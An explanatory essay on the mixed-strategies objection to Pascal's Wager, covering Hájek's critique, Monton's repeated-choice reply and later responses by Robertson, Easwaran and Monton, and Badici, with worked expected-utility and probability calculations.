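# Mixed strategies and Pascal's Wager: Monton's reply to Hájek

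## The Wager and the objection from mixed strategies

Pascal's Wager is an argument for believing in God, or at least for trying to. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician and philosopher, left it among the unfinished notes that make up his *Pensées*. Pascal held that reason cannot settle whether God exists and that everyone must still live one way or the other, so he treated the question as a bet. The believer gains an infinite reward if God exists and loses at most something finite if God does not. Any chance of the infinite reward, however small, then outweighs whatever a person might give up for it.

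Most critics of the Wager attack its assumptions. Some point out that there may be many gods with incompatible demands, or that an atheist may give God's existence no chance at all; others doubt that infinite value makes sense. The objection from mixed strategies leaves these assumptions in place. Antony Duff published it in *Pascal's Wager and Infinite Utilities* (1986), and Alan Hájek developed it in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003). They argued that, by Pascal's own arithmetic, other courses of action, such as letting a coin decide whether to seek belief, are worth exactly as much as seeking it, so the Wager does not require anyone to seek it. Bradley Monton replied in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* (2011) that a person whose coin lands the wrong way faces the same choice again. The objection has been used to mean two rather different claims, and how much of the Wager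 Monton's reply could save depends on which one is meant.

### Expected utility and the three premises

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, evaluates an act by its expected utility. This is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much the agent values it) by its probability, then adding the results. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson give the example of a bet that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads and costs $1 if it lands tails. For someone whose utility equals the dollar amount, taking the bet has an expected utility of (½ × 10) + (½ × −1) = 4.5. Declining it has an expected utility of 0, so that person should take the bet.

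Hájek's version of the Wager applies the same rule to religious commitment. It has three premises:

1. A rational person gives God's existence some positive probability.
2. The table below gives the utilities, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers whose exact size does not matter.
3. A rational person performs whichever act has the greatest expected utility, if there is such an act.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
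|---|---|---|
| **Wager for God** | ∞ | f₂ |
| **Wager against God** | f₁ | f₃ |

The conclusion is that rationality requires you to wager for God. Wagering for God means resolving to believe in God and living in a way that fosters belief, because people generally cannot believe things at will. (Monton speaks of choosing to believe.) Hájek takes Pascal to mean a commitment that lasts until death, and anyone who does not make that commitment now, including someone who tries to abstain, is for now wagering against God.

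Let p be your probability that God exists. The two expected utilities are:

- Wager for God: ∞ × p + f₂ × (1 − p) = ∞
- Wager against God: f₁ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite

With an infinite reward, wagering for God has the higher expected utility whatever the probability that God exists, provided it is above zero. A finite reward would not guarantee this. Suppose salvation were worth a million units, a religious life were worth −100 units if God does not exist, and wagering against God were worth nothing either way. Someone who gives God's existence one chance in a thousand would have an expected utility of about 900 from wagering for God, and should do it. At one chance in a million, the expected utility falls to about −99, so that person should not.

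The calculation relies on a few rules for ∞, which Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, sets out as the arithmetic of the extended real numbers, meaning the ordinary real numbers with ∞ and −∞ added:

- ∞ + r = ∞ for any real number r
- ∞ × r = ∞ for any real number r greater than zero
- ∞ × 0 = 0
- ∞ − ∞ has no defined value

Hájek calls the first property reflexivity under addition and the second reflexivity under multiplication. The first has good support in Pascal, who wrote that adding a unit to infinity does not increase it and who thought of salvation as the best thing possible. The second lets the argument ignore the size of p. The third explains why premise 1 matters. For an atheist who sets p at exactly zero, the infinite reward drops out, leaving only f₂ and f₃ to compare, and the premises do not specify how these compare. The Wager does not need the fourth as long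 as no outcome is infinitely bad, and Hájek reads Pascal as making the unbeliever's loss finite.

### Coins, dice and lottery tickets

Each row of the table is a pure strategy, in which the agent does one thing or the other outright. An agent can also let a chance device decide which of the two to do, and decision theorists call that a mixed strategy. Hájek's first example uses a fair coin. If it lands heads you wager for God, and if it lands tails you wager against. Before the toss, the expected utility of this plan is

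½ × ∞ + ½ × [f₁ × p + f₃ × (1 − p)] = ∞.

Half of ∞ is still ∞, and adding a finite amount doesn't change that, so the person who tosses the coin has the same expected utility as the person who commits at once.

A die works just as well. Wager for God only if it lands six, and the sum begins with ⅙ × ∞, which is again ∞. Hájek and Jackson use a lottery with a million tickets, where you wager for God only if ticket number one wins:

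(1/1,000,000) × ∞ + (999,999/1,000,000) × (a finite number) = ∞.

Hájek also considers the strategy of wagering for God only if you see a meteor quantum-tunnel through a mountain. The size of the chance that you will see this makes no difference, as long as it is a positive real number.

Nothing like this happens with finite utilities. The table below uses the earlier example of the person who gives God's existence one chance in a thousand. It compares a reward of a million units with an infinite one, keeping the other utilities as before.

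| Strategy | Chance of wagering for God | Expected utility, reward of 1,000,000 | Expected utility, reward of ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | 1 | 900.1 | ∞ |
| Coin | 1/2 | 450.05 | ∞ |
| Die | 1/6 | about 150 | ∞ |
| Million-ticket lottery | 1/1,000,000 | about 0.0009 | ∞ |
| Wager against God outright | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the finite column, mixing a better act with a worse one gives an expected utility between the two, so a person who wants the most expected utility has no reason to mix. In the infinite column, every mixture has infinite expected utility. Premise 3 selects an act only when its expected utility is higher than that of every other act, and here infinitely many acts tie for the highest. Monton describes an atheist who is tempted to pick a die with a very large number of sides, match the expected utility of belief, and probably avoid the trouble of believing.

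Hájek and Jackson note that the premises still rule out wagering against God outright, since doing so has only finite expected utility. But Pascal wanted a much stronger conclusion than that a rational person should leave some chance of coming to believe.

The arithmetic behind all this was in print before either Duff or Hájek. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey compared an act that gives the agent a .99 chance of heaven with one that gives a .01 chance. The agent "would and should strongly prefer" the first, Jeffrey wrote, yet the theory ranks them together, because .99 × ∞ and .01 × ∞ are both ∞. Jeffrey's reaction is surely the common one. The objection does not depend on thinking that a coin toss really is as good a route to heaven as a firm commitment, only on the fact that Pascal's premises provide no way to rank one above the other. (Several later proposals,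 some of them Hájek's own, repair the argument by supplying one.)

### A narrow claim and a broad one

Hájek claims first that deliberately randomising between the two pure strategies has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright, and then that every act does. Whatever you do, there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God, and that chance multiplied by ∞ is ∞. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Pascal's Wager*, also by Hájek, gives the example of someone who ignores the question and goes out for a hamburger. That person may still convert one day, so eating the hamburger has infinite expected utility. So does devil worship, since even a devil worshipper's efforts to avoid belief might fail.

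The passage Hájek quotes from Duff already has this broad form. Duff argued that no course of action can make it "absolutely certain" that he will not come to believe in God, and that every course of action therefore has infinite expected value. In *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, Graham Oppy concludes that the Wager gives no guidance about what to do now, because any act might turn out to be the first step towards belief.

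Hájek accepts almost all of Duff's argument but corrects one point. The probabilities in an expected utility calculation are those of a particular agent, who could in principle be certain of never coming to believe. For that person the broad claim fails, because ∞ × 0 = 0. To extend the argument to every rational agent, Hájek adds the principle of regularity, which requires a rational person to give probability 0 only to what is logically impossible and probability 1 only to what is logically certain. It is logically possible that you will end up wagering for God, so regularity requires you to give this a probability above zero, whatever you plan to do.

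One reason to accept regularity is that the usual rules for learning from evidence never move a probability away from 0. Someone who starts at 0 on a matter of fact will stay there whatever happens, which looks dogmatic. Hájek also cites Abner Shimony's result that a person who violates regularity can find acceptable a set of bets that could lose money overall but could not make any. Regularity would help Pascal in particular, because it provides the defence of premise 1 that he never gave. If God's existence is logically possible, regularity forbids setting p at zero.

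Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, rejects regularity, arguing that some logically possible propositions deserve probability 0. In his example, it is logically possible that a woman named Jones had no parents, but it would be unreasonable for her not to be certain that she did. Jordan concedes that such certainty could lead to bad bets but thinks this bearable, since only a nearly omniscient bookmaker could exploit it. This is a fair point against regularity as a universal rule, but it does little to help someone avoid the broad claim. Jones has overwhelming evidence that she had parents, whereas few atheists have evidence that good about what they will believe in thirty years, and people do convert.

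The argument also has a smaller gap in its arithmetic. The rule ∞ × r = ∞ covers positive real numbers, but regularity guarantees only that the probability of ending up wagering for God is above zero. Some theories allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, and the rule does not apply to those. The broad claim therefore requires that the chance of conversion, however small, not be infinitesimal. That seems a safe assumption for most people.

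Hájek calls the appeal to regularity "overkill". The broad claim needs only agents who assign some positive probability to their own conversion, for whatever reason, and he holds that the coin toss alone had already refuted the Wager. Monton addresses deliberate randomising in his reply and grants that this leaves the broad claim unanswered.

If the broad claim is right, every act open to a rational agent has the same expected utility, so no decision is better than any other and practical reasoning is useless. Disbelieving Pascal's premises does not obviously help. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a twist that Hájek calls "Pascal's Revenge", in which you think the premises are probably false but give some small positive probability to your situation being just as Pascal describes it. That probability multiplied by ∞ is still ∞, so every act that ties for Pascal ties for you too.

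Duff suggests that this result might look like a *reductio ad absurdum* of the Wager and, more specifically, that something is wrong with trying to combine infinity and probability at all. Hájek agrees that the result is absurd but attributes it to the particular arithmetic of ∞, and he spends much of his paper building representations of infinite value that work better in expected utility calculations.

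### Is the argument invalid, or its table incomplete?

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Several of the Wager's critics, including J. L. Mackie, Nicholas Rescher and Ian Hacking, had explicitly conceded that it is valid and looked for the mistake in its premises. Hájek says it is invalid, because you can accept all three premises, toss the coin, and have done everything they require of a rational person. Hájek (2018) maintains this view in *The (In)validity of Pascal's Wager*, where he finds all three versions of Pascal's argument invalid.

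In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy describes the fault differently, locating it in the table, which allows for only two actions when there are many. On this diagnosis, premise 2 is false, and correcting it makes the argument invalid.

Hájek anticipated the point in a note to the 2003 paper. He replies that decision theorists ordinarily list only the pure strategies in a table, and that the mixed strategies then "come for free" because the entries for the pure strategies determine their expected utilities. Nobody could list all the mixed strategies, because there is one for every probability between 0 and 1, and so uncountably many. By the ordinary standards of the field, then, a table with two rows is complete, and the mistake lies in the step from the table to the conclusion. Hájek does not press this hard, since Pascal's text is obscure enough that there may be no fact about which mistake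 Pascal made, and the argument is unsound either way. Bartha states the condition explicitly, calling the Wager invalid "provided that we allow mixed strategies".

Hájek's answer is convincing for the coin, the die and the lottery ticket, but it fits the broad claim less well, because going out for a hamburger is not a mixture of the two rows as a coin toss is. On Hájek's definition, a person who does not take up the religious life today is wagering against God today, and so belongs in the bottom row. He also allows, in another note, that such a person may wager for God later and still receive the infinite reward. But then f₁ cannot be the right entry for the bottom row when God exists, since that outcome includes some chance of ∞. Taken this way, the broad claim is an objection to premise 2, and the charge of invalidity depends on the coin toss and similar cases.

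## Monton's argument from repeated choice

Monton accepts the arithmetic of the objection. Before the roll, a plan to believe in God if a die lands on 1, and otherwise to stay an atheist, has infinite expected utility, and a rational person may adopt it. But Monton replies that if the die doesn't land on 1, as will usually happen with a many-sided die, the person still has to decide whether to believe.

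### The steps

For a die with n sides, the argument runs as follows:

1. Letting the die decide has infinite expected utility, so it is rational to do so.
2. The die lands on some number other than 1. The expected utility of that course of action is now finite, because the chance of belief that it offered has gone.
3. You are an atheist or agnostic again, facing the choice you faced before the roll.
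4. Since it was rational to roll the first time, you should roll again, and keep doing so after every miss.
5. With probability 1, the die will land on 1 after a finite number of rolls, and you will then believe.
6. You can see this in advance, so it is rational to skip the rolling and choose to believe now.

Step 5 is ordinary probability theory. Each roll misses with probability 1 − 1/n, and the rolls are independent, so the chance of still not believing after k rolls is (1 − 1/n)^k.

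| Number of rolls (k) | Still not believing, 6-sided die | Still not believing, 1,000-sided die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 99.0% |
| 100 | about 1 in 83 million | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | about 1 in 22,000 |

For any fixed number of sides, this chance falls towards 0 as the rolls continue. An endless run of misses is logically possible, but its probability is 0. An atheist cannot avoid this result by choosing a die with infinitely many sides, because the objection works only if the chance of rolling a 1 is a positive real number.

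One objection is that you may not live long enough to roll the die as many times as you need to. This is hardly a problem with a 1,000-sided die, since 10,000 rolls at one every ten seconds take little more than a day. But with a billion sides and one roll a second, it would take about 22 years to reach an even chance of having rolled a 1. Monton first answers that the rolls could in principle happen as fast as you like, because any stretch of time, however short, contains infinitely many instants. (If the first roll takes half a minute, the second a quarter of a minute, and so on, any number of rolls fits within a minute.) Monton then allows that nobody may be able to roll so quickly in practice, but says that you can still see where the process would end if you kept going. It therefore seems rational to embrace the result you fully expect.

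But a mortal with a billion-sided die does not fully expect that result. Someone who rolls it once a week for 50 years has less than one chance in 300,000 of ending up a believer. Monton needs some reason why this person should be guided by what would happen to someone with unlimited rolls.

### Whether you have to roll again

Step 4 moves from "it was rational to roll" to "you should roll again". But the objection showed only that rolling ties with outright belief for the highest expected utility, which makes rolling permissible. An act that was permissible once is permissible again in the same circumstances, but it does not become compulsory.

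Part of the gap closes once you recall, with Hájek and Jackson, that the premises still rule out wagering against God outright. After a miss, then, you may not simply obey the die and stay an atheist for good. You have to do something with infinite expected utility. Another roll would qualify, and so would a coin toss or outright belief. If you keep choosing the same die, step 5 follows. (You could also switch to dice with more and more sides, which Monton's critics went on to discuss.)

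This also makes the original plan odd. The plan was to believe if the die landed on 1 and otherwise remain an atheist. But after a miss, premise 3 rules out remaining an atheist, because other acts with infinite expected utility are available. If you expect to still accept Pascal's premises after the roll, you cannot expect to follow the plan as it stands, because a miss would not settle the question. Monton does not put it quite this way, but this is probably the most persuasive part of his argument.

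But staying an atheist has finite expected utility only if you have no chance of believing later, and the argument assumes that you will face the choice again. If you decline to roll today but think you may roll tomorrow, you have some chance of believing tomorrow, so your expected utility today is infinite. The premises therefore rule out refusing every chance of belief for the rest of your life, but not refusing on any particular day.

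Monton needs only that the decision can come up again, and Hájek allows in the 2003 paper that it can. Hájek's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nevertheless describe the Wager as a single decision "that you do not get to repeat". That remark comes from a discussion of why anyone should maximise expected utility. A common answer is that someone who plays the same gamble many times will tend to get an average reward close to its expected utility. This doesn't help Pascal, since nobody receives salvation repeatedly and takes the average. Monton's repeated rolls don't change this, because they stop at the first success.

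### Belief now or belief later

Even if steps 1 to 5 are correct and you have as many rolls as you need, step 6 still has to show that believing now is better than rolling until you believe.

With finite utilities, it is usually irrational to keep tossing a coin until it tells you to do what you could have done at once. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go to the dentist, goes if it lands heads, and tosses again whenever it lands tails. If the visit is worth 100 units and each toss uses up 1 unit in time and worry, going straight there is worth 100. Tossing first is worth 98 on average, since a fair coin takes an average of two tosses to land heads. A sensible person would skip the tosses, because this person ends up going to the dentist anyway.

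Monton's last step has the same appeal, but the arithmetic no longer supports it. Belief now has an expected utility of ∞, and so does rolling until you believe, since subtracting the disutility of the rolls changes nothing (∞ − 2 = ∞). Premise 3 therefore ranks the two routes equally. The original objection, that Pascal's premises leave outright belief tied with other acts, still applies at this point.

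Monton could add a rule for breaking ties, perhaps that between two acts of infinite expected utility you should choose the one with fewer finite disadvantages. This would favour direct belief for people who find rolling dice tedious, but a die that is likely to take a long time to land on 1 for people who enjoy life as atheists and want more of it first. A rule of choosing the act with the higher probability of salvation would do better, but only because the number of rolls is limited. A mortal who relies on dice might die before rolling a 1, whereas with unlimited rolls both routes lead to belief with probability 1 and tie again. Monton tries to explain away this limit, but under the second rule it would be the best reason for not rolling. Neither rule is among Pascal's premises, however, and Monton wants to defend the original argument without reformulating it.

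### Hájek's note and the losing ticket

Hájek had considered this reply eight years before Monton published it. In note 13 of his 2003 paper (Monton cites it as note 11), Hájek asks whether, if your coin lands the wrong way, you are "really back where you started" and should therefore wager for God outright. He answers "Not so" and gives two reasons.

The first reply to Monton is that a good strategy can have a disappointing result. Fire insurance is worth buying even if your house never burns down and you would have done better to keep the money. Similarly, tossing the coin was not a mistake just because it landed tails. This is true, but Monton agrees that the toss was rational and asks what you should do after it. The comparison with insurance seems to favour Monton, because a homeowner whose policy runs out after a year without a fire has the same reason to buy insurance as before.

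Hájek considers the second reason more important. When the coin lands the wrong way, Hájek says, "your expectation does not change", and you still enjoy infinite expectation "whatever you do next". Monton calls this a mistake and offers a finite example. You own a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $500 in a draw on Monday, so its expected value is $50. If you lose on Monday, the ticket is worth nothing, and it would be silly to keep valuing it at $50 just because it was worth that when you got it. Likewise, a rational agent updates on the result of a roll, which changes the expected utility of the course of action chosen earlier.

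Monton is clearly right about the ticket and about the roll that has missed. But Hájek's phrase "whatever you do next" most naturally refers to future acts. Just before the note, Hájek claims broadly that everything a rational person might do has infinite expected utility. Read in that light, Hájek's point is that you have lost one ticket and still hold others. Suppose you had ten of Monton's tickets, each for a separate draw. Together they would be worth $500, and losing the first draw would leave you with $450. If the prize in each draw were worth ∞ instead, the ten tickets would be worth ∞ before the first draw, and so would the remaining nine after it.

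The lottery example does not answer this claim. To answer it, Monton would have to show that at least some of the things you might do after a miss give you no chance of believing. Step 2 assumes this when it returns you to the position of an atheist with no prospect of the reward. That is hard to reconcile with step 5, in which the same person will come to believe with probability 1. If you are going to keep rolling, your prospects after a miss are as good as they were before it.

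Hájek's answer also has a problem. The note is attached to his claim that the coin toss alone refutes the Wager. If the note relies on the chance that anything a person does will lead to conversion, the refutation depends on more than the coin toss. Without that further claim, "whatever you do next" is too strong, because remaining an atheist for good would have only finite expected utility. Hájek could instead claim only that, after tails, another toss and outright belief both have infinite expected utility, so the premises do not single out outright belief then or later. This would be enough to make the argument invalid unless Monton can defend step 6.

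### Waiting fifty years

Monton ends with three caveats. One is that the argument does not apply to Hájek's repaired versions of the Wager, in which a coin toss is worth less than a firm commitment. Monton claims that mixed strategies give no reason to prefer the repaired versions to Pascal's original.

The second caveat is a new objection to the Wager. You could decide now to remain an atheist or agnostic for 50 years and then believe. If q is the probability that you will live that long and carry out the plan, and p is the probability that God exists, your chance of the infinite reward is q × p. As long as q × p is a positive real number, the plan has infinite expected utility. This holds whether you are 30 and will probably live to 80, or 70 and would have to reach 120. It also holds for a longer delay, provided you think you have some chance of living through it.

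Monton concedes that the argument from repeated choice does not work against this strategy. A missed die roll removes the chance it offered and puts the person back at the start, but this never happens during the wait because the plan's expected utility remains infinite for the whole 50 years. When the time is up, the same reasoning permits another delay. Someone who kept postponing belief would die without believing, yet each postponement would have infinite expected utility as long as the person thought there was some chance of keeping the resolution.

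Monton presents delay as a separate problem for Pascal, but it also weakens the case against mixed strategies. Even if you have to roll again after a miss, the premises don't specify when. Suppose you roll a 1,000-sided die once every ten years and live long enough for five rolls. Your chance of ever rolling a 1 is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. At each point before the last roll, your plan has infinite expected utility, so you could follow the premises for 40 years and very probably never believe. Monton can still reply that unlimited rolls would end in belief, but that again assumes a version of you with far more time.

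### Believing without trying

The third caveat is that Monton's argument assumes you can believe at will when the die lands on 1, and nearly everyone may be unable to do this. Pascal imagines an unbeliever who protests that he is made unable to believe, and advises him to act like the faithful by taking holy water and having masses said. Anderson and Collette (2018), in *Wagering With and Without Pascal*, discuss this as Pascal's "regimen". They regard the mixed-strategies objection as a sophism, but say that if it works against the Wager alone, it also works against the Wager combined with the regimen. You can toss a coin to decide whether to go to mass, just as you can to decide whether to believe. Monton's reply would carry over too, since someone who skips mass this week because of the toss can toss again next week.

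Repetition does not help with a different problem, which Monton credits to Duff. Suppose that trying to believe would give you a 60% chance of success, and that you have a 0.1% chance of coming to believe without trying. The expected utilities are:

- Try to believe: 0.6 × p × ∞ + (a finite amount) = ∞
- Do not try: 0.001 × p × ∞ + (a finite amount) = ∞

Trying to believe is 600 times as likely to succeed as not trying, but both have the same expected utility. Monton accepts that an ordinary atheist or agnostic life therefore has "arguably infinite" expected utility for anyone who might come to believe without trying, and that the paper gives such people no incentive to try. Its conclusion applies only to agents who can choose whether to believe. Monton says that mixed strategies do not free these agents from the obligation to believe.

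Counting the effort itself as wagering for God would enlarge that group. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that a follower of Pascal could reply that God might fully reward a genuine attempt to believe, or that such an attempt might already be a form of belief. In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy doubts that anything less than belief would earn the infinite reward in Pascal's theology. Even if it would, the same problem arises for the effort, because a person who makes no effort this year may make one next year.

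Much the same is true of people who can believe at will, because controlling a choice does not make you certain how you will make it later. An atheist who could start believing at any moment, and who thinks there is a small chance of doing so at 60, has infinite expected utility now without tossing anything. So Monton's conclusion applies to fewer people than it seems to. They must control their beliefs and also be certain that they will never choose belief unless they do so now or a die makes them. Regularity rules out that kind of certainty, and few people have it.

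Monton's paper therefore leaves the broad claim almost unchanged. Monton keeps ∞ and does not solve the difficulty. The philosopher Alexander Pruss describes the same difficulty and responds by replacing ∞ with a kind of infinite number that allows finer distinctions.

The argument from repeated choice does not directly cover someone who ignores the Wager and goes out for a hamburger. This person rolls no die and so never learns that the chance of conversion has gone, which means that step 2 does not apply. One could extend the argument by treating each day as a roll and each evening without a conversion as a miss. If the chance of converting were one in a million each day, it would come to about 1% over 30 years, and over an unlimited life the person would convert with probability 1. Monton does not argue this way, and the analogy has an obvious weakness, because a die has the same number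 of sides on every roll, whereas an atheist may become a little less likely to convert each year.

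## Replies to Monton: shrinking chances and endless rolls

Monton's prediction that the die will eventually land on 1 assumes that you keep rolling the same die. In *Some Mixed Strategies Can Evade Pascal's Wager*, Robertson (2012) replied that you could switch to a bigger die after each miss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of the example, you roll a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided die, and so on, with a die of (n + 1)² sides on trial n. You start believing in God as soon as one lands on 1.

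Every die in this series has a finite number of sides, so every roll has infinite expected utility. You therefore do what Pascal's premises require at each step, and there is always another roll. But the chance that you will ever come to believe in God is only ½.

### Why the chance stops at one half

The die on trial n misses with probability

1 − 1/(n + 1)² = n(n + 2)/(n + 1)² = [n/(n + 1)] × [(n + 2)/(n + 1)].

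To find the chance of still not believing after N trials, multiply these together for n = 1 up to N. The two brackets can be multiplied separately, and in each case nearly everything cancels:

- ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1)
- 3/2 × 4/3 × 5/4 × … × (N + 2)/(N + 1) = (N + 2)/2

The chance of still not believing after N trials is therefore (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)), which approaches ½ as N grows but never falls below it.

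| Trials (N) | Sides on the latest die | Still not believing, Robertson's dice | Still not believing, same 4-sided die throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 9 | 66.7% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 16 | 62.5% | 42.2% |
| 10 | 121 | 54.5% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 10,201 | 50.5% | practically 0 |

By the same formula, if the first N dice have all missed, the chance that a later one will land on 1 is 1/(N + 2). This chance starts at ½, drops to ⅓ after one miss and is 1/12 after ten. Each miss therefore leaves you with a lower chance of ever believing than you had before. In Pascal's arithmetic, though, your expected utility stays the same, since 1/12 × ∞ is as large as ½ × ∞. An atheist who finds an even chance of conversion too high can start later in the series, for example with the million-sided die, which makes the chance of ever believing one in a thousand.

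### How fast the chances have to shrink

Even if an atheist rolls a bigger die each time, the probability of eventually converting can still be 1. Suppose the atheist tosses a coin, then rolls a 3-sided die, then a 4-sided one, adding one side each time. The chance of still not believing after N rolls is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × N/(N + 1), or 1/(N + 1), which falls to 0 as N grows.

When rolls are independent and each has a chance of success below 1, whether you are certain to believe eventually depends on the sum of those chances. If the sum grows without limit, you will believe at some point with probability 1, but if it is finite, you may never believe.

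The first half of the test follows from the fact that 1 − x is never more than e^(−x). The chance that every roll so far has missed is therefore at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the chances so far, and this goes to 0 as S grows without bound. In the second half, the sum is finite, so after some point the remaining chances add up to less than ½. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that all the remaining rolls miss is more than ½. The finitely many earlier rolls could all have missed too, since none was certain to succeed.

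With an ordinary die, the sum ⅙ + ⅙ + ⅙ + … grows without limit. So does ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, although very slowly. Robertson's chances, ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, add up to about 0.645.

Monton could answer that whatever made the first die a rational choice should make it the rational choice again. But every die ranks equally under the premises, so they give you no reason to stay with your first choice. Robertson's example is also stronger than the example of the mortal with a billion-sided die, because Robertson's atheist has unlimited rolls and may still never believe.

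### Rolling at every instant

Kenny Easwaran and Monton answered Robertson in *Mixed Strategies, Uncountable Times, and Pascal's Wager* (2012). They point out that if you can roll at any instant, you can finish Robertson's whole sequence in as short a time as you like, say a minute. You then have an even chance of still being an atheist, and by Monton's argument you should roll again. If you repeated the sequence every minute, your chance of still being an atheist after ten minutes would be 1 in 1,024.

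This does not yet defeat Robertson, because the atheist can apply the same method to whole sequences of rolls. In the first minute, the atheist starts Robertson's series at the 16-sided die, which gives a ¼ chance of belief by the end of the minute. In the second minute, the atheist starts at the 81-sided die, for a chance of 1/9, and so on, so that minute k gives a chance of 1/(k + 1)². These are Robertson's original chances, now one per minute instead of one per roll, so the chance of ever believing is again ½. The atheist could then fit all those minutes into one and repeat the process.

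Easwaran and Monton therefore turn to uncountably many rolls. An infinite collection is countable if its members can be arranged in a list that leaves none out. Robertson's rolls and those in the minute-by-minute version are countable, but the instants in a minute are uncountable, because every list of them misses some. Easwaran and Monton prove that if you use a mixed strategy at uncountably many times, each with a positive chance of wagering for God, then with probability 1 you wager for God at least one of those times.

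A short counting argument shows why, if the rolls are independent:

1. Every positive chance is at least 1/m for some whole number m.
2. Sort the rolls into groups: those with a chance of at least ½, those with a smaller chance that is still at least ⅓, and so on.
3. The groups can be listed. If each held only finitely many rolls, all the rolls could be listed too, which contradicts the assumption that they are uncountable.
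4. So at least one group holds infinitely many rolls, each with a chance of at least some fixed 1/m.
5. The probability that k of these rolls all miss is at most (1 − 1/m)^k, which falls to 0 as k grows.

No choice of dice avoids this result, because there are too many rolls for the sum of the chances to stay finite, however fast you try to make them shrink.

Easwaran and Monton concede that nobody could physically carry out such a series of rolls. Rolling faster would not be enough. If each roll takes some time, however little, and no two overlap, then the rolls are countable. Each roll's stretch of time contains a point that is a fraction when measured in minutes and that lies in no other roll's stretch, and all the fractions can be listed. Making each roll take half as long as the one before would let you finish Robertson's sequence, but not uncountably many rolls. That would require rolls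 that take no time, or many rolls at once.

It is also hard to say when the belief would begin. Suppose you roll a six-sided die at every instant after noon until you believe. By any moment after noon, however early, you have had infinitely many instants to roll, so with probability 1 you should already believe. But then no roll can be the one that converts you, because infinitely many earlier rolls would all have had to miss. Monton's original series always has a first success, but a series with a roll at every instant need not have one, so an instruction to start believing at the first success may not specify a time.

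### What an idealised self can tell you

Easwaran and Monton do not think it matters that making all the rolls is physically impossible. They say you should do what an idealised version of yourself who could make them all would eventually do. That idealised self ends up believing, so you should believe outright.

Some idealisations of this kind are harmless. If someone who never made arithmetic mistakes would choose a different mortgage from the one you prefer, you have good reason to think again, because that person is solving your problem correctly. But the person who rolls dice at every instant has options that you lack, not just better reasoning, and extra options can change what it is sensible to do. Someone who could view every flat in the city this afternoon should turn down a merely decent one and find the best, but if you only have time to see three, you might be wise to take the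 decent one, even though you could also turn it down.

In the Wager, on Pascal's assumptions, you lose no expected utility by copying the idealised self, since outright belief has infinite expected utility for you too. But this shows only that belief is permissible, which the critics never denied. Monton needs belief to be required, and the appeal to the idealised self gives no reason why a person with a few decades to live should not spend them rolling a large die instead.

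It also isn't obvious what the idealised self would do. The theorem describes someone who rolls uncountably many times, but someone able to do that need not do it. An immortal could roll one of Robertson's dice each day and have infinite expected utility every morning, yet still have an even chance of never believing.

There are also more general reasons to be careful with supertasks, in which an agent completes infinitely many choices. Bacon (2011), in *A paradox for supertask decision makers*, describes problems in which an agent can respond rationally to any single choice in the series but not to all of them, even though the choices are independent. Bacon's cases are not about Pascal, but they show that sound reasoning about each step may not extend to the whole series. Monton argues from what you should do after each miss to what you should do now in light of the completed process.

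### Choices that do not come back

Badici (2019) rejects Monton's argument from repeated choice, or iterated mixed strategies, arguing that its assumptions are even more questionable than those of the original objection. One assumption is that a person can choose again after a miss. Badici imagines a computer set to update automatically, whose owner has irreversibly given a system administrator the power to change that setting. The owner made one decision and cannot make it again.

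Suppose you could do the same with the coin toss, so that tails would settle the matter for life. Before the toss, the plan would have infinite expected utility. After tails, your prospects would be finite, as Monton says, but you could not be required to toss again because you would have no further choice to make. Badici observes that Robertson's series, if adopted as a single decision of this kind, would be equivalent to tossing one fair coin, since each gives a ½ chance of belief.

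People can't really bind themselves like this. An atheist can promise never to think about God again and then think about God anyway. But an imagined case is enough to show that the argument is invalid if Pascal's premises allow it, and nothing in them requires a wager against God to be open to revision. Monton would have to add that premise, which is plausible for human beings and much easier to accept than uncountably many rolls.

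Hájek treats wagering for God as a course of life that lasts until death. A person can revise a decision against God on any day, but a decision for God counts only if the person never gives it up. Easwaran and Monton make the standard assumption that you cannot go back after wagering for God. Without it, their theorem would show only that you believe at some time, perhaps briefly. Suppose an atheist has a 1% chance of converting each year, and a believer has a 3% chance of losing faith. Over a very long life, this person would spend about a quarter of the years as a believer, and could die in any year.

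On Hájek's definition, someone who later loses faith never wagered for God. This makes the assumption true by definition, but it creates a problem for using a die to decide whether to wager. If the die lands on 1, you can start going to mass that week, but until you die, nobody can tell whether you have wagered for God.

### Infinite costs and random choices

Badici also compares repeated rolling with the St. Petersburg game, a standard puzzle about infinite expected value. In one version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays you $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected payoff (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8, …), so the total is infinite. Yet with probability 1, the game ends after finitely many tosses and pays a finite amount. Badici holds that Monton's argument is not rescued by a six-sided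 die having probability 0 of never landing on 1, just as the St. Petersburg paradox is not solved by the coin having probability 0 of never landing heads.

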